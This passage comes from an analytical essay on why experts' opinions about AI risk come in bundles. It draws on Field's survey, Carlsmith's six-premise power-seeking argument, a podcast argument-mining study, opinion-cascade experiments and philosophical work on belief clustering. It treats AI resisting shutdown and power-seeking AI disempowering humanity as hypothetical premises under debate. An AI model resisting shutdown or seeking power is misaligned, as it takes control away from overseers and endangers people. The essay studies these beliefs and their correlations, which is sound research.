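| Ines | 10% | 17% | 3.9% |
| Tomas | 50% | 45% | 15.5% |
| Viktor | 90% | 73% | 27.1% |

Each time q rises by 40 points, the estimate for shutdown rises by 28 points and the estimate for catastrophe by 11.6. The answers lie on a straight line, so their correlation is exactly 1. This correlation would arise even if no party, employer or friends had taught the three researchers which opinions belong together.

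Real researchers also disagree about how dangerous AI with goals would be. Suppose two researchers hold each of the three values of q, and in each pair, one gives AI with goals a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other gives it a 50% chance. The correlation between the six researchers' estimates for shutdown and catastrophe falls to 0.62. If the survey questions were also as unreliable as the American policy questions of the 1970s, the measured correlation would be 0.62 × 0.43, or about 0.27, just above Field's cutoff of 0.25. One disputed premise could therefore produce links as strong as the weakest ones in Field's network, though this doesn't show that it did.

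Field's data would allow a partial test, because the survey asked about goals, off switches and overstated risks. If disagreement about goals explains why the other two opinions are correlated, that correlation should be much weaker after controlling for goals. It probably wouldn't fall to zero, because a single five-point rating is a rough measure of q.

### Reasoning within a person, correlation across people

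The correlation of 1 doesn't show how any of the three would respond to news. Suppose they learn that an advanced AI system has resisted shutdown, and treat this only as evidence that it has goals. Ines's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe rises from 3.9% to about 15%, Tomas's from 15.5% to about 27%, and Viktor's from 27% to about 30%. Viktor's estimate hardly changes because he was already nearly sure about the goals.

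Beliefs can also depend on one another in everybody's reasoning without being correlated across people. Suppose four researchers all put q at 50%. Two think AI with goals would have a 60% chance of resisting shutdown, and the other two think it would certainly resist. In each pair, one gives AI with goals a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other gives it 40%. If they agree with Ines about AI without goals, their overall estimates are 35% or 55% for resisting shutdown and 10.5% or 20.5% for catastrophe, and each researcher has a different combination. The correlation between the two estimates is therefore 0, but all four researchers would raise both if they learned that AI had goals.

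A premise that everyone accepts can't explain a correlation, however important it is to each person's reasoning. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, for example, both sides forecast that AI would outperform humans at most mental work by 2100. Both may have relied on that forecast in their reasoning, but it couldn't explain why their estimates of the danger differed.

### A longer argument

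In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, set out a six-premise case for expecting a catastrophe by 2070. He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise (shortened) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability of getting this far |
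|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would do so but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AI systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
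| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He considered the numbers unstable, and found that the total ranged from about 1% with low guesses for the premises to about 40% with high ones.

Several of Field's statements fit into this sequence. Someone who thinks future AIs will be tools without goals doubts that people will build the kind of system in the first two premises. The statement about self-preservation drives is close to the fourth premise, and someone who thinks people can always turn AIs off would reject the fifth. But *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists power-seeking, disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims, and a person can accept one without accepting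 the next. Logic sets only an upper limit on the probability of all six premises. Someone who gives the first four together a 14% chance can't give all six more than that, but she could give them 13% or 0.1%.

Accepting the argument's conclusion also constrains a person's other beliefs more than rejecting it does. Someone who gives the whole sequence at least a 50% chance has to give every premise at least 50%, and about 89% on average, but someone who gives it less than 1% only has to reject one premise firmly. One skeptic might think the technology is centuries away, while another expects it soon and thinks it will be easy to control. People who are alarmed by this argument should therefore share a whole set of beliefs, while the skeptics may have little in common except their conclusion.

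The 2070 deadline creates a fairly weak logical link between timelines and risk. If Carlsmith had put the first premise at 90% instead of 65% and left the others alone, his total would have risen only from 5.1% to 7.1%. For researchers who are already confident that AGI will arrive before the deadline, an earlier date by itself barely changes the estimate of risk. This may partly explain why timelines and risk were only weakly correlated among the AI safety leaders and thinkers surveyed in February 2026. Most of them expected AGI decades before 2100, the deadline in the survey's question about disaster. Arguing that earlier AGI is more dangerous requires a further premise, such as that early arrival leaves less time to make AI safe.

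Carlsmith warned that people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are, because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have turned out true. Suppose governments are equally likely to be careful or careless, and two safety failures each have an 80% chance of happening under careless governments and a 20% chance under careful ones. Each failure has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of both is 34%, because the first failure is evidence that governments are careless. People who hold these beliefs but multiply 50% by 50% get 25%, because they overlook the correlation their beliefs imply.

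Someone can consistently reject Carlsmith's argument and still think AI is dangerous. He left out other dangers, such as people using AI to gain power, and noted that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false.

### Where podcast guests disagree

Koçak and colleagues looked for such connections in real arguments. The September 2026 version of their study covers episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarized what each guest said about the effects of AI and broke it down into conclusions and supporting premises. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their work with the source and produced the final version.

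The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They compared the optimistic arguments with the pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same guest, and labeled 7,526 of 9,182 pairs (82%) as having conclusions that one person could not hold together. The share was much lower for arguments about jobs (37%) and human relationships (26%), where guests with opposite attitudes were often talking about different things.

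For each disagreeing pair, the models then looked for premises that contradicted each other. They classified a contradiction as derivative if settling another one would remove it, and as a root otherwise. The table compares the root disagreements with all the premises in the arguments, averaged across pairs.

| Type of premise | Example from a guest's argument | Share of premises | Share of roots |
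|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Gradual development lets engineers add guardrails as they go | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | A claim that nobody can test is speculation, not science | 5.5% | 4.0% |

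Guests disagreed mostly about what causes what and about what will happen, even though facts were the most common type of premise. Value judgments made up a smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises. The small difference for definitions could be due to chance.

Of the 19,499 contradictions, 12,761 were roots. The other 6,738, about a third, would disappear if the guests settled a root. These resemble the example of Ines, Tomas and Viktor, where one disputed premise leads to several different answers. But pairs with at least one contradiction averaged 1.7 roots, so a single premise usually didn't explain everything the two guests disagreed about.

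The investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI could kill everyone, contradicted each other on four points. Their argument had two root disagreements, over whether the case for existential risk can be tested and whether it contradicts itself. Their disagreement about whether AI could plausibly destroy humanity depended on the second. Someone who thinks the case is incoherent has a reason to reject many of its forecasts at once.

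The study also provides weak evidence that skeptics' reasons are more varied. The models sorted the optimistic arguments into 38 causal mechanisms and the pessimistic ones into 32, although there were fewer optimistic conclusions. Twelve guests gave the most common pessimistic mechanism, that a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. Optimists variously argued that superintelligence isn't close, that machines lack the drives that evolution gave humans, that rival AIs would restrain one another, and that a truly intelligent system would understand ethics. A person could believe one of these and doubt the others. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises on average than optimistic ones (5.85 against 5.47). This may reflect the need to defend every step, but guests who expected an unsympathetic audience may also have argued at greater length.

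These results describe a small and unusual group of people. One podcaster chose the guests, and he may have preferred those with clear positions. The 7,526 pairs also amount to far fewer independent observations, because each optimistic conclusion could appear in as many as 106 of them. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their confidence intervals.

A more serious problem for measuring logical constraint is that the models filled in missing premises as if each guest were trying to be coherent. At least one premise was missing for 76% of the conclusions in the whole collection. A guest who knew that two opinions go together, but not why, could therefore be credited with a connecting argument she had never considered. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which suggests that the models rarely misrepresented the summaries. But the students did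 not check the later decisions about which disagreements were roots.

The guests' private reasoning may also have differed from what they said. Converse observed that people who hold two beliefs because both suit their interests often later develop an argument that connects them. A transcript would contain the same argument whether it led a guest to the beliefs or came after them.

### Opinions that logic leaves open

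Arguments can explain some pairs of opinions about AI much better than others.

| Pair of opinions | Connection by inference |
|---|---|
| AI will have its own goals; it will resist shutdown | Likely, because most goals are easier to reach if the system keeps running |
| AI will resist shutdown; it will cause a catastrophe | Likely, if both depend on its having goals |
| AGI will arrive by 2070; AGI will cause a catastrophe by 2070 | The second can't be more probable than the first |
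| AGI is dangerous; humanity should delay it | Only with a judgment about costs and benefits, and a belief that delay would help |
| AGI will arrive soon; humanity should build it as fast as possible | None without further premises |
| AI is dangerous to people; people could wrong an AI | None without further premises |

A forecast alone can't determine how fast someone wants AI to develop. Suppose two researchers agree that delaying AGI by twenty years would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 3%. Because the delay cuts the risk by two percentage points, it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than 50 times as bad as losing twenty years of AGI's benefits. A researcher who thinks it would be 20 times as bad should want AGI now, and one who thinks it would be 1,000 times as bad should want to wait.

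If most researchers weigh these considerations in roughly the same way, those who see less danger will tend to want AGI sooner, as the experts in Field's survey did. A finding from the University College London survey is harder to explain by logic. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. A researcher who believes AGI is coming anyway could argue that responsible people should build it first, but could equally well argue that society should use all the time it has to prepare.

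Two of the podcast guests also drew different conclusions from a shared prediction. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected automation to eliminate jobs. Altman thought the change would make society richer and was no cause for concern, while Dalio wanted governments to treat it as an emergency. They disagreed about whether the gains would be widely shared and whether the labor market would recover without help, and also about how much harm to some people is acceptable when the average person benefits.

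Familiarity can make such open questions look settled. The Shakers, a religious community that had withdrawn from the world, loved labor-saving devices and built an early washing machine. Converse noted that visitors who knew the Amish, another such community, expected the Shakers to reject new technology too.

The moral status of AI is a useful comparison because no obvious argument connects it with danger, and Field found that experts' views on it correlated only minimally with their other opinions. We would expect this if arguments explain the bundling, but also if the camps had never adopted positions on the subject. A better test would compare experts who know the argument for instrumental convergence with experts who don't. If the argument is responsible, beliefs about goals and off switches should correlate more strongly among those who know it. Only about 41 of Field's 111 respondents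 were familiar with the term beyond having heard of it, so the comparison could detect only a very large difference. People who know the argument well have also often spent time in communities where most people accept it, and could have learned the conclusion there along with the reasoning.

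## How much of the bundling comes from outlook, career and community?

Someone who learns about instrumental convergence in a safety reading group will probably hear other opinions there, some of which may have little to do with the argument. Converse thought that constraint comes mostly from people picking up opinions together in this way, and from broad premises he called crowning postures. His example was the social Darwinist belief in the survival of the fittest, which linked many narrower opinions.

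The AI safety and AI ethics communities both study the harms of AI, but they seem to start from different concerns. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that the safety community treats alignment as a problem of control, while the ethics community treats it as a problem of justice. A researcher who thinks first about control will want to know whether people can switch a system off, while one who thinks first about justice will ask whose values the system serves and who suffers from its mistakes.

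An outlook, unlike the disputed premise that divided Ines, Tomas and Viktor, applies beyond AI. Many skeptics in the adversarial collaboration assumed that the world usually changes slowly. If that outlook produces their opinions on AI, they should also expect slow progress in fusion power and gene therapy. A survey of AI researchers could test this with a few questions about such fields, but none seems to have done so.

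### What a job does to opinions

People in the same position share interests and information, so they often independently reach the same combination of opinions. Converse gave the example of a dispute in the Catholic Church over bringing priests closer to the lives of modern workers. Anyone who knew the church could predict that the lower clergy would mostly support the change and the hierarchy would not. He compared such patterns to spurious correlations, in which two things occur together because both depend on a third. People then develop arguments that make the combination look principled.

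The arguments for combining a set of views can be good without explaining why people combine them. By the 1960s, the American temperance movement against alcohol seemed a natural ally of small-town Republicans. About eighty years earlier, it had important alliances with the urban left, which its supporters defended equally well from temperance doctrine.

There is little evidence that people's jobs determine their opinions about AI risk. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median probability of disaster in the AI Impacts survey, and answers on the LEAP panel also differed little between professions. Still, every community in the debate has an interest in which view prevails. Employees of AI companies benefit if the public trusts their products, safety researchers attract more funding if people fear a catastrophe, and ethics researchers gain if governments pay attention to present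 harms.

Even a clear difference in opinion between people in different jobs could have several explanations. Among the researchers Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed, those at companies took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. The company researchers may have seen unreleased systems that the academics had not. They may also have had a financial reason to believe in rapid progress, or have joined those companies because they already expected it.

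A job and an opinion can become correlated even when neither interests nor information matter. *Assortative Social Networks and Neutral Cultural Evolution*, a page of research notes, considers what happens if people copy their acquaintances and mostly know people like themselves. An opinion that starts in one laboratory will then spread through similar laboratories before it reaches others. A survey would show that the opinion is more common among people with a certain kind of job, although it could just as easily have started elsewhere.

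### Ten parallel worlds

The strongest evidence that bundles can be arbitrary comes from an experiment on American voters. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, randomly divided 2,271 Democrats and Republicans among ten online "worlds". Participants gave opinions on 20 statements about possible future controversies, chosen because few people already had a view on them. One statement, about robot lawyers, was close to the subject of AI.

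In two of the worlds, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, they saw which party had been more likely to agree so far, with the statement shown in blue for Democrats, red for Republicans and purple for a tie. Each answer updated what the next person in that world saw, and nobody knew that other worlds existed.

The information greatly increased the division between the parties. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap in agreement was 29 percentage points, compared with about 10 in the worlds without the information. Among the rest, it was 21 points, compared with about 8. But on 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were the more favorable party in some worlds and Republicans in others. Between any two of the eight worlds, the parties had swapped sides on 49% of the statements, about what chance would produce.

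The first ten people's answers largely determined the result. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The gap in the worlds without information was a weaker predictor (the paper gives the correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another).

Opinions on unrelated subjects also became correlated. In one world, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think life would be better in 100 years (−0.23), and in another they were more likely to (0.20). The pooled-groups formula shows how this can happen. Suppose 72% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans agree with each of two statements, and the answers are unrelated within each party. The gap on both statements is 0.44, so the added covariance is:

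0.5 × 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.048

A yes-or-no answer that splits the population evenly has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation is about 0.19. If the first few people had tipped one of the statements the other way, the correlation would be −0.19. Across all pairs of statements, the correlations in one world explained only 3% of the variation in the correlations in another. Correlations of around 0.2 are only slightly below the 0.25 cutoff in Field's network, so links as weak as Field's weakest could plausibly arise this way.

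AI researchers know much more about AI than these voters knew about robot lawyers, and a second version of the experiment suggests that early opinions may therefore sway them less. Before giving their own opinions, another 2,310 people picked the most plausible reason for their party's position and predicted which party would agree more. The best predictions won $100. This time the gap between the parties in the worlds without information predicted the outcome better (0.69) than the first ten people's answers did (0.42). Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks made people pay less attention to what others had said and more to each statement's appeal to a party.

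Chance should therefore have had less influence on researchers' views about whether AI will resist being switched off, which has a long technical literature, than on their views about newer questions. For example, few researchers had a settled view when they first asked whether companies should publish the weights of their most capable models, and a handful of prominent people may have decided which camp took which side. This is conjecture, since nobody can rerun the debate with different people speaking first.

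### Learning what goes together

In the experiment, people could see which side their party was on. Bundles may also form when nobody belongs to a party. In 2018 the sociologists Amir Goldberg and Sarah Stein proposed a model called associative diffusion, in which people learn from one another which opinions go together, rather than the opinions themselves.

Each simulated person has a preference for or against several practices, which can stand for opinions, and a record of how strongly each pair seems to be connected. At every step, one person watches another express two opinions and strengthens the connection between those opinions in her own record. She then tries a random change to the weaker of her two preferences on them, and keeps it only if it makes her preferences fit her record better, so that she feels similarly about opinions that seem connected. Her preferences affect which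 opinions she expresses when somebody watches her.

Suppose Ines and Viktor hear a speaker predict that AGI will arrive within five years and then call for governments to license large AI projects. The speaker gives no argument connecting the two opinions, but both listeners conclude that they go together. Their views on licensing then move in opposite directions, because Viktor already expects AGI soon and becomes more supportive, while Ines thinks the prediction is silly and becomes less so.

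If people simply copied one another's opinions, a population in which everyone meets everyone would eventually agree, and camps could last only if they rarely met. In associative diffusion, opposing bundles can develop even when everybody mixes, and Goldberg and Stein argued that dividing the population into clusters makes this less likely. DellaPosta and Davoodi (2021) argued in *The Complexity of Associative Diffusion* that this claim about clusters doesn't hold in large networks. Goldberg and Stein replied that their critics had programmed the updating of preferences incorrectly, and that their claim holds in networks of any size once this is fixed.

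The argument is about simulated people, so it can't show how AI researchers acquire their opinions. But it does mean that bringing opposing camps to the same conferences might not reduce the bundling of their opinions, and could even increase it.

### Knowing what colleagues expect

People may also know which opinions go together and adjust their answers to fit. Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022), in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, surveyed 961 Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative. On each of 16 issues, respondents gave their own opinion and said how much other liberals (or conservatives) would approve of their voting for a candidate with a certain position. About half could win $2 by matching their group's most common answer, which gave them a reason to report the norm accurately instead of projecting their own views onto it.

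Norms were more tightly organized than opinions. A single factor explained 52% of the variance in what people thought their group expected, but 37% in what they themselves wanted. When people departed from their group's position, they did so knowingly in 37% of cases among liberals and 39% among conservatives. Weak constraint therefore doesn't always come from ignorance of which positions go together, although Converse tended to assume it did. Some supposed norms also turned out not to exist. For instance, conservatives had no majority view about what other conservatives expected on health-care spending.

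To test whether norms affect opinions, Groenendyk and colleagues asked a random half of the respondents about the norms before asking for their own opinions. This half gave opinions closer to the norms than the other half did, by 0.28 points on an 11-point scale for liberals and 0.22 for conservatives. People who identified with neither group showed no significant effect. The shifts are small, but they came only from changing the order of the questions. Years of conversation with colleagues could have a larger effect. However, some respondents may have changed only what they were willing to say.

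The same questions would work well for AI researchers. Safety researchers could estimate how their colleagues would react if they said that people can always turn AIs off, and company engineers could estimate how their colleagues would react if they put P(doom) at 30%. The answers would separate researchers who don't know their community's position from those who know it and disagree. If researchers gave different views of their own when asked about their colleagues first, some of their constraint would come from a wish to fit in.

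Social groups could bundle AI researchers' opinions even without official parties. Elder and O'Brian, in *Social Groups as the Source of Political Belief Systems*, found that Americans often know which nonpartisan social groups support a policy better than they know the parties' positions, and that people with this knowledge have more coherent opinions. A researcher may similarly know what "safety people" or "ethics people" think about a proposal before studying it.

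### Safety and ethics

AI safety and AI ethics developed in ways that would help packages of opinions spread. According to Roytburg and Miller, AI safety began with philosophical arguments about existential risk by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these into a technical agenda, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, heavily influenced the field. AI ethics drew on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and focused on the harms of systems already in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Ahmed and colleagues that describes AI safety as an "epistemic community" with shared commitments, shared methods and overlapping sources of funding. The community grew up mostly outside universities and has its own terminology.

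Roytburg and Miller measured the division using 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labeled papers by their keywords and authors by their papers, then looked at who had written with whom. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. In the co-authorship network, 17% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

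The 83% figure exaggerates the separation, because a shared paper counts toward both coauthors' labels and makes them more likely to match. If every researcher wrote three papers, chose each paper's subject by flipping a coin, and got the label of the majority, two researchers who shared one paper would have the same label 62.5% of the time, rather than 50%. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in match, so the comparison with shuffled networks can't correct for it. Also, 51% of the authors had keywords from both fields in their papers. The percentages are consistent only if each of these authors was counted on one side or the other.

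Silva and Oduro compared the topics of AI safety and AI ethics papers. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences and identified 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

| Share of papers | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Rely on automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Analyze the inside of a model | 38% | 2% |
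| Study human participants | 1% | 11% |
| Appear at general machine learning or language conferences | 97% | 66% |

Some of these differences follow from the definitions, since a paper on social bias in language models was usually classed as ethics. Still, researchers in the two fields work with different kinds of evidence, which could lead them to different opinions without any pressure to conform. They also publish at many of the same large conferences, so they can easily learn about each other's views.

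These data don't measure opinions. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers, while control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for 1.3%. Many people who write safety papers may not be worried about extinction, and an ethics researcher may be worried about it. Co-authorship shows where a package of opinions could spread easily, but not whether one has spread.

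Claims about motives go further beyond the evidence. Silva and Oduro, following Gebru and Torres, trace much of the safety movement's thinking to eugenics and regard its neglect of racial harm as a result. The neglect is well documented in the abstracts, none of which names Black communities. But the history of an idea can't show why a particular researcher holds it today. The evidence also can't confirm the suspicion that company researchers dismiss extinction risk because regulation would cost their employers money, or that ethics researchers dismiss it because it competes for attention. Shared funding is ambiguous too, because funders may change the opinions of the people they support or choose people who already agree with them.

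### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about which opinions will be correlated, and where.

| Source of the bundle | Opinions connected by an argument | Opinions with no such connection | Different communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from disputed premises | Correlated | Uncorrelated | Same bundles, if they dispute the same premises |
| General outlook | Correlated | Correlated if the outlook bears on both, even outside AI | Same bundles |
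| Interests of a job | Correlated if both serve the job | Correlated if both serve the job | Same bundles wherever people do the same job |
| Opinions learned as a package | Correlated | Correlated | Different bundles |

Correlations between beliefs about goals and off switches can't distinguish these explanations, because all of them allow for one. Correlations between opinions with no obvious connection are more useful, but the little evidence available is mixed. In Field's survey, views on the moral status of AIs had almost no correlation with other views, which favors the explanation that people infer some beliefs from others. Researchers who think AGI is inevitable also tend to want AI developed quickly, which fits better with people adopting opinions as a package, or with a general enthusiasm for technology.

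A comparison between communities would be more informative. Suppose fear of an AI catastrophe went with concern for farm animals among safety researchers close to effective altruism, but not among those who came from computer security. No argument about AI leads to a conclusion about farm animals, so inference could hardly explain the difference. Views on regulation might also differ by community. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction might be more likely than their colleagues to oppose regulation if they work at AI companies, but more likely to support it if they are ethics researchers. That reversal would be weaker evidence of packaging, because ethics researchers could consistently doubt extinction and want regulation to prevent discrimination. The survey would also need to ask about present harms, so that researchers could check whether the reversal remained after controlling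 for the answers.

It is also hard to be sure that two opinions have no logical connection, as the temperance movement's changing allies show. An experiment could avoid relying on anyone's judgment about this. Converse expected intelligent people who share a posture to agree more about its implications if they hear them from others than if they work them out alone. Researchers could give new doctoral students the same arguments about AI goals, then ask half of them to decide alone what follows for a new policy question. The other half would be split into several separate groups, as in the experiment by Macy and colleagues, and would see earlier answers from their own group. If everyone reached much the same conclusion, the arguments would explain it, but if each group settled on a different conclusion, the early answers would explain the differences.

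### Joining a community or learning from it

Even if communities have different bundles of beliefs, their members may have held those beliefs before joining, since people choose where to work and whom to spend time with partly because of what they already believe. In the invented example below, researchers rate the danger of AI from 1 to 5 before some of them join a safety institute and again two years later.

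| | Members before joining | Members two years later | Others, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| People join because they are worried | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| The institute makes people worried | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

A single survey at the end would give averages of 4.2 and 2.8 in both cases. Selection can produce a bundle as well as a difference in averages. If effective altruist groups attract people who already worry about both AI and animals, the two concerns will be correlated among researchers as a whole, even if no member changed her mind after joining. A company that hires enthusiasts would produce a bundle of optimistic opinions in the same way.

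To separate selection from influence, a panel study would have to interview researchers before they join an institute and keep interviewing those who leave. Suppose ten people join, and five rate the danger 2 while the other five rate it 4. If three of those who rated it 2 quit because they feel out of place, the average rises from 3 to 3.4 without anybody becoming more worried.

The panel also needs a comparison group, because news about AI may alarm everyone at once. Applicants to safety fellowships would be a good choice, because those who narrowly won a place and those who narrowly missed one probably began with similar opinions. A later difference between them would be evidence that the fellowship influenced them. Researchers could make the same comparison for internships at AI companies.

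If the fellows became more worried about AI, they might have heard better arguments. Changes in opinions unrelated to their reasons for applying would be better evidence of the community's influence. For example, someone might apply because she fears losing control of AI, and two years later also share her colleagues' views on farm animals and charity. If applicants who narrowly missed a place did not change in the same way, she probably learned those views from the community, although she may have heard good arguments for them there too.

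LEAP already surveys the same experts repeatedly, but most of them have established careers and joined their communities long ago. First-year doctoral students in machine learning would be better subjects, since many have yet to choose a community.

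## What can be inferred when expert opinions come in bundles?

When a researcher's opinions match those of her camp, a reader usually can't tell whether the match came from arguments, an outlook or colleagues. Some philosophers think the match is a reason for suspicion. Michael Huemer made this argument about politics, in a passage that a blog reposted as *The clustering of political beliefs* (2008). He calls two beliefs logically unrelated when neither would, if true, be evidence for or against the other. Support for gun control and support for abortion rights seem unrelated in this sense, yet Americans who hold one tend to hold the other. Huemer would expect no correlation between such beliefs if people formed them by reasoning alone.

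Huemer considered an innocent explanation for the clusters, that some people are better than others at finding the truth and so hold many unrelated true beliefs. But this would produce only one cluster, because people who are bad at finding the truth should make scattered mistakes. American politics has a second cluster, whose members give the opposite answers. Huemer thought it implausible that many people are drawn toward falsehood in general, so he concluded that probably neither cluster is the true one.

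### Being right about everything

Joshi (2020), in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, developed the argument using nine political statements on subjects such as abortion, carbon taxes, the minimum wage and policing. Among 406 people on Mechanical Turk, the first dimension accounted for 44.2% of the variance in answers to the nine statements, compared with the 11% expected if the answers were uncorrelated.

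Joshi compares politics with a hard physics quiz. Physicists' answers would cluster around the correct set, while other people would guess. On nine yes-or-no questions, a guesser has a 1 in 512 chance of getting them all wrong, so the guesses would not form a second cluster. People who consistently chose the wrong answers would have to be "anti-reliable", meaning wrong more often than chance.

A partisan who thinks her side is right about all nine political statements therefore has to explain why the other side is anti-reliable on so many separate subjects. Low intelligence doesn't explain it, because it would lead to guessing rather than consistent error. The most promising explanation Joshi considers is Jonathan Haidt's theory that conservatives respond strongly to loyalty, authority and sanctity, while liberals mostly respond to harm and fairness. Liberals could say that the extra concerns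 mislead conservatives, and conservatives could say that liberals are missing something. But Joshi suspects that Haidt's questionnaire detects only the things that conservatives hold sacred, such as chastity. He thinks it more likely that neither side is right about everything, and that confident partisans should become less confident.

### Two replies

Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, replies with a model in which nobody is anti-reliable. Suppose people answer ten unrelated questions, and those who think independently have a 60% chance of being right on each. About 0.6% of them will get all ten right. Any particular set of answers with one mistake is rarer (0.4%), so the correct set is the most common one. Everyone else copies all ten answers from a randomly chosen leader, who is typically wrong about four. People therefore form one cluster around the truth and another around each leader.

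Someone who finds that she is at the center of one of two such clusters should raise her probability of being right about everything from 0.6% to about 50%. Her confidence in the answers that both clusters share should rise to nearly 100%, but her confidence in each disputed answer should fall from 60% to about 50%. So on the disputed questions, Hedden's model supports much the same conclusion as Joshi's argument. Hedden adds that other evidence could break the tie, such as the arguments on each question or the person's memory of how she formed her opinions.

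The model also does not easily explain a conspicuous camp of independent thinkers. Out of 1,000 of them, only about six would give the fully correct set of answers. If each were right 90% of the time on every question, about 350 would, but then there would be little disagreement to explain. The model further assumes that people do better than chance on every question. If misleading evidence gave everyone a 40% chance of answering one question correctly, the independent thinkers' most common set of answers would include the wrong answer to that question.

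Dellsén, in *Interthematic Polarization*, argues that sensible people can end up with bundles of opinions by deciding whom to trust. Suppose Viktor is certain that Ines is wrong about whether AI will have goals. Before learning her view, he thought she was equally likely to be a careful source, right 90% of the time, or a careless one, right half the time. Her apparent mistake lowers the chance that she is careful to 17%, so he should expect her to be right about an unrelated question only 57% of the time. If he started with the same assumptions about a colleague who agrees with him about goals, he should expect that colleague to be right 76% of the time. If Viktor then follows his colleague on the unrelated question, two opinions with no logical connection become correlated.

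Dellsén also replies to Joshi that people who rely on misleading sources can be wrong about many subjects without being psychologically drawn to falsehood. Dellsén adds that people can trust their own side without believing it is always right, just as they reasonably rely on a weather forecaster who is wrong one day in ten. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) similarly attributes trust in one's own side to the inference that its members are more likely to be right.

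These replies defend a camp's members against the charge of irrationality, but they give an outsider little reason to believe the camp. Viktor's trust is well placed only if he was right about goals, and Ines can use the same reasoning to distrust him.

### Are opinions about AI risk unrelated?

Joshi's argument applies only to opinions that are independent of one another. He imagines an engineer planning a moon landing who believes that lunar gravity is 2.62 m/s² when it is 1.62. Her calculations will be consistently wrong, and her one false belief explains this without any strange psychological theory. Joshi says that clustering likewise raises no special problem if a single principle underlies all the disputed opinions.

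Opinions about goals, off switches and catastrophe are like the engineer's calculations, because one disputed premise can change all of them. Joshi's argument therefore has little force against either camp's central beliefs, but more where a camp's members also agree about matters the premise doesn't settle.

A general principle often doesn't settle policy questions by itself. Joshi considers whether concern for the worst-off could explain liberal opinions on immigration, affirmative action and the minimum wage. It could, but only when combined with claims about disputed facts, such as whether a higher minimum wage puts poor people out of work. Caution about AI has the same limitation. A cautious person still needs to know whether open models help attackers more than defenders before deciding if companies should publish their models' weights. Her view on whether one country should pause also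 depends partly on what its rivals would do. If nearly everyone in a cautious camp agreed on both policies, caution alone would not explain their agreement.

The 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity is a better example of opinions with no obvious connection. Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). AI could help someone make a pathogen, but the argument that AI will resist shutdown is no reason to expect nuclear war. Some participants may have thought civilization fragile in general, or given higher probabilities to every unlikely event. Some also shared a community. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to figures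 from the full report quoted by a commenter on the announcement. A reader who hears a high P(doom) could therefore ask the same person about nuclear war, to see how much of the estimate is specific to AI.

### Five answers from one judgment

Suppose one of two camps is right about five questions and the other is wrong about all five, and a reader thinks each camp is equally likely to be the right one. She then learns that a researcher agrees with the first camp on all five. If the researcher judged each question separately, with a 60% chance of being right each time, each answer multiplies the odds in favor of the first camp by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Together, the five answers multiply the odds by about 7.6, which makes the first camp about 88% likely to be right.

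But if the researcher judged only whether AI will have goals and derived the other four answers from that, the reader has learned about only one judgment, and the first camp is 60% likely to be right. Treating the five answers as separate evidence would count that judgment five times. For the same reason, someone who already agrees with a camp about goals, off switches and catastrophe doesn't have three separate reasons to trust it about regulation.

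### How many experts are there?

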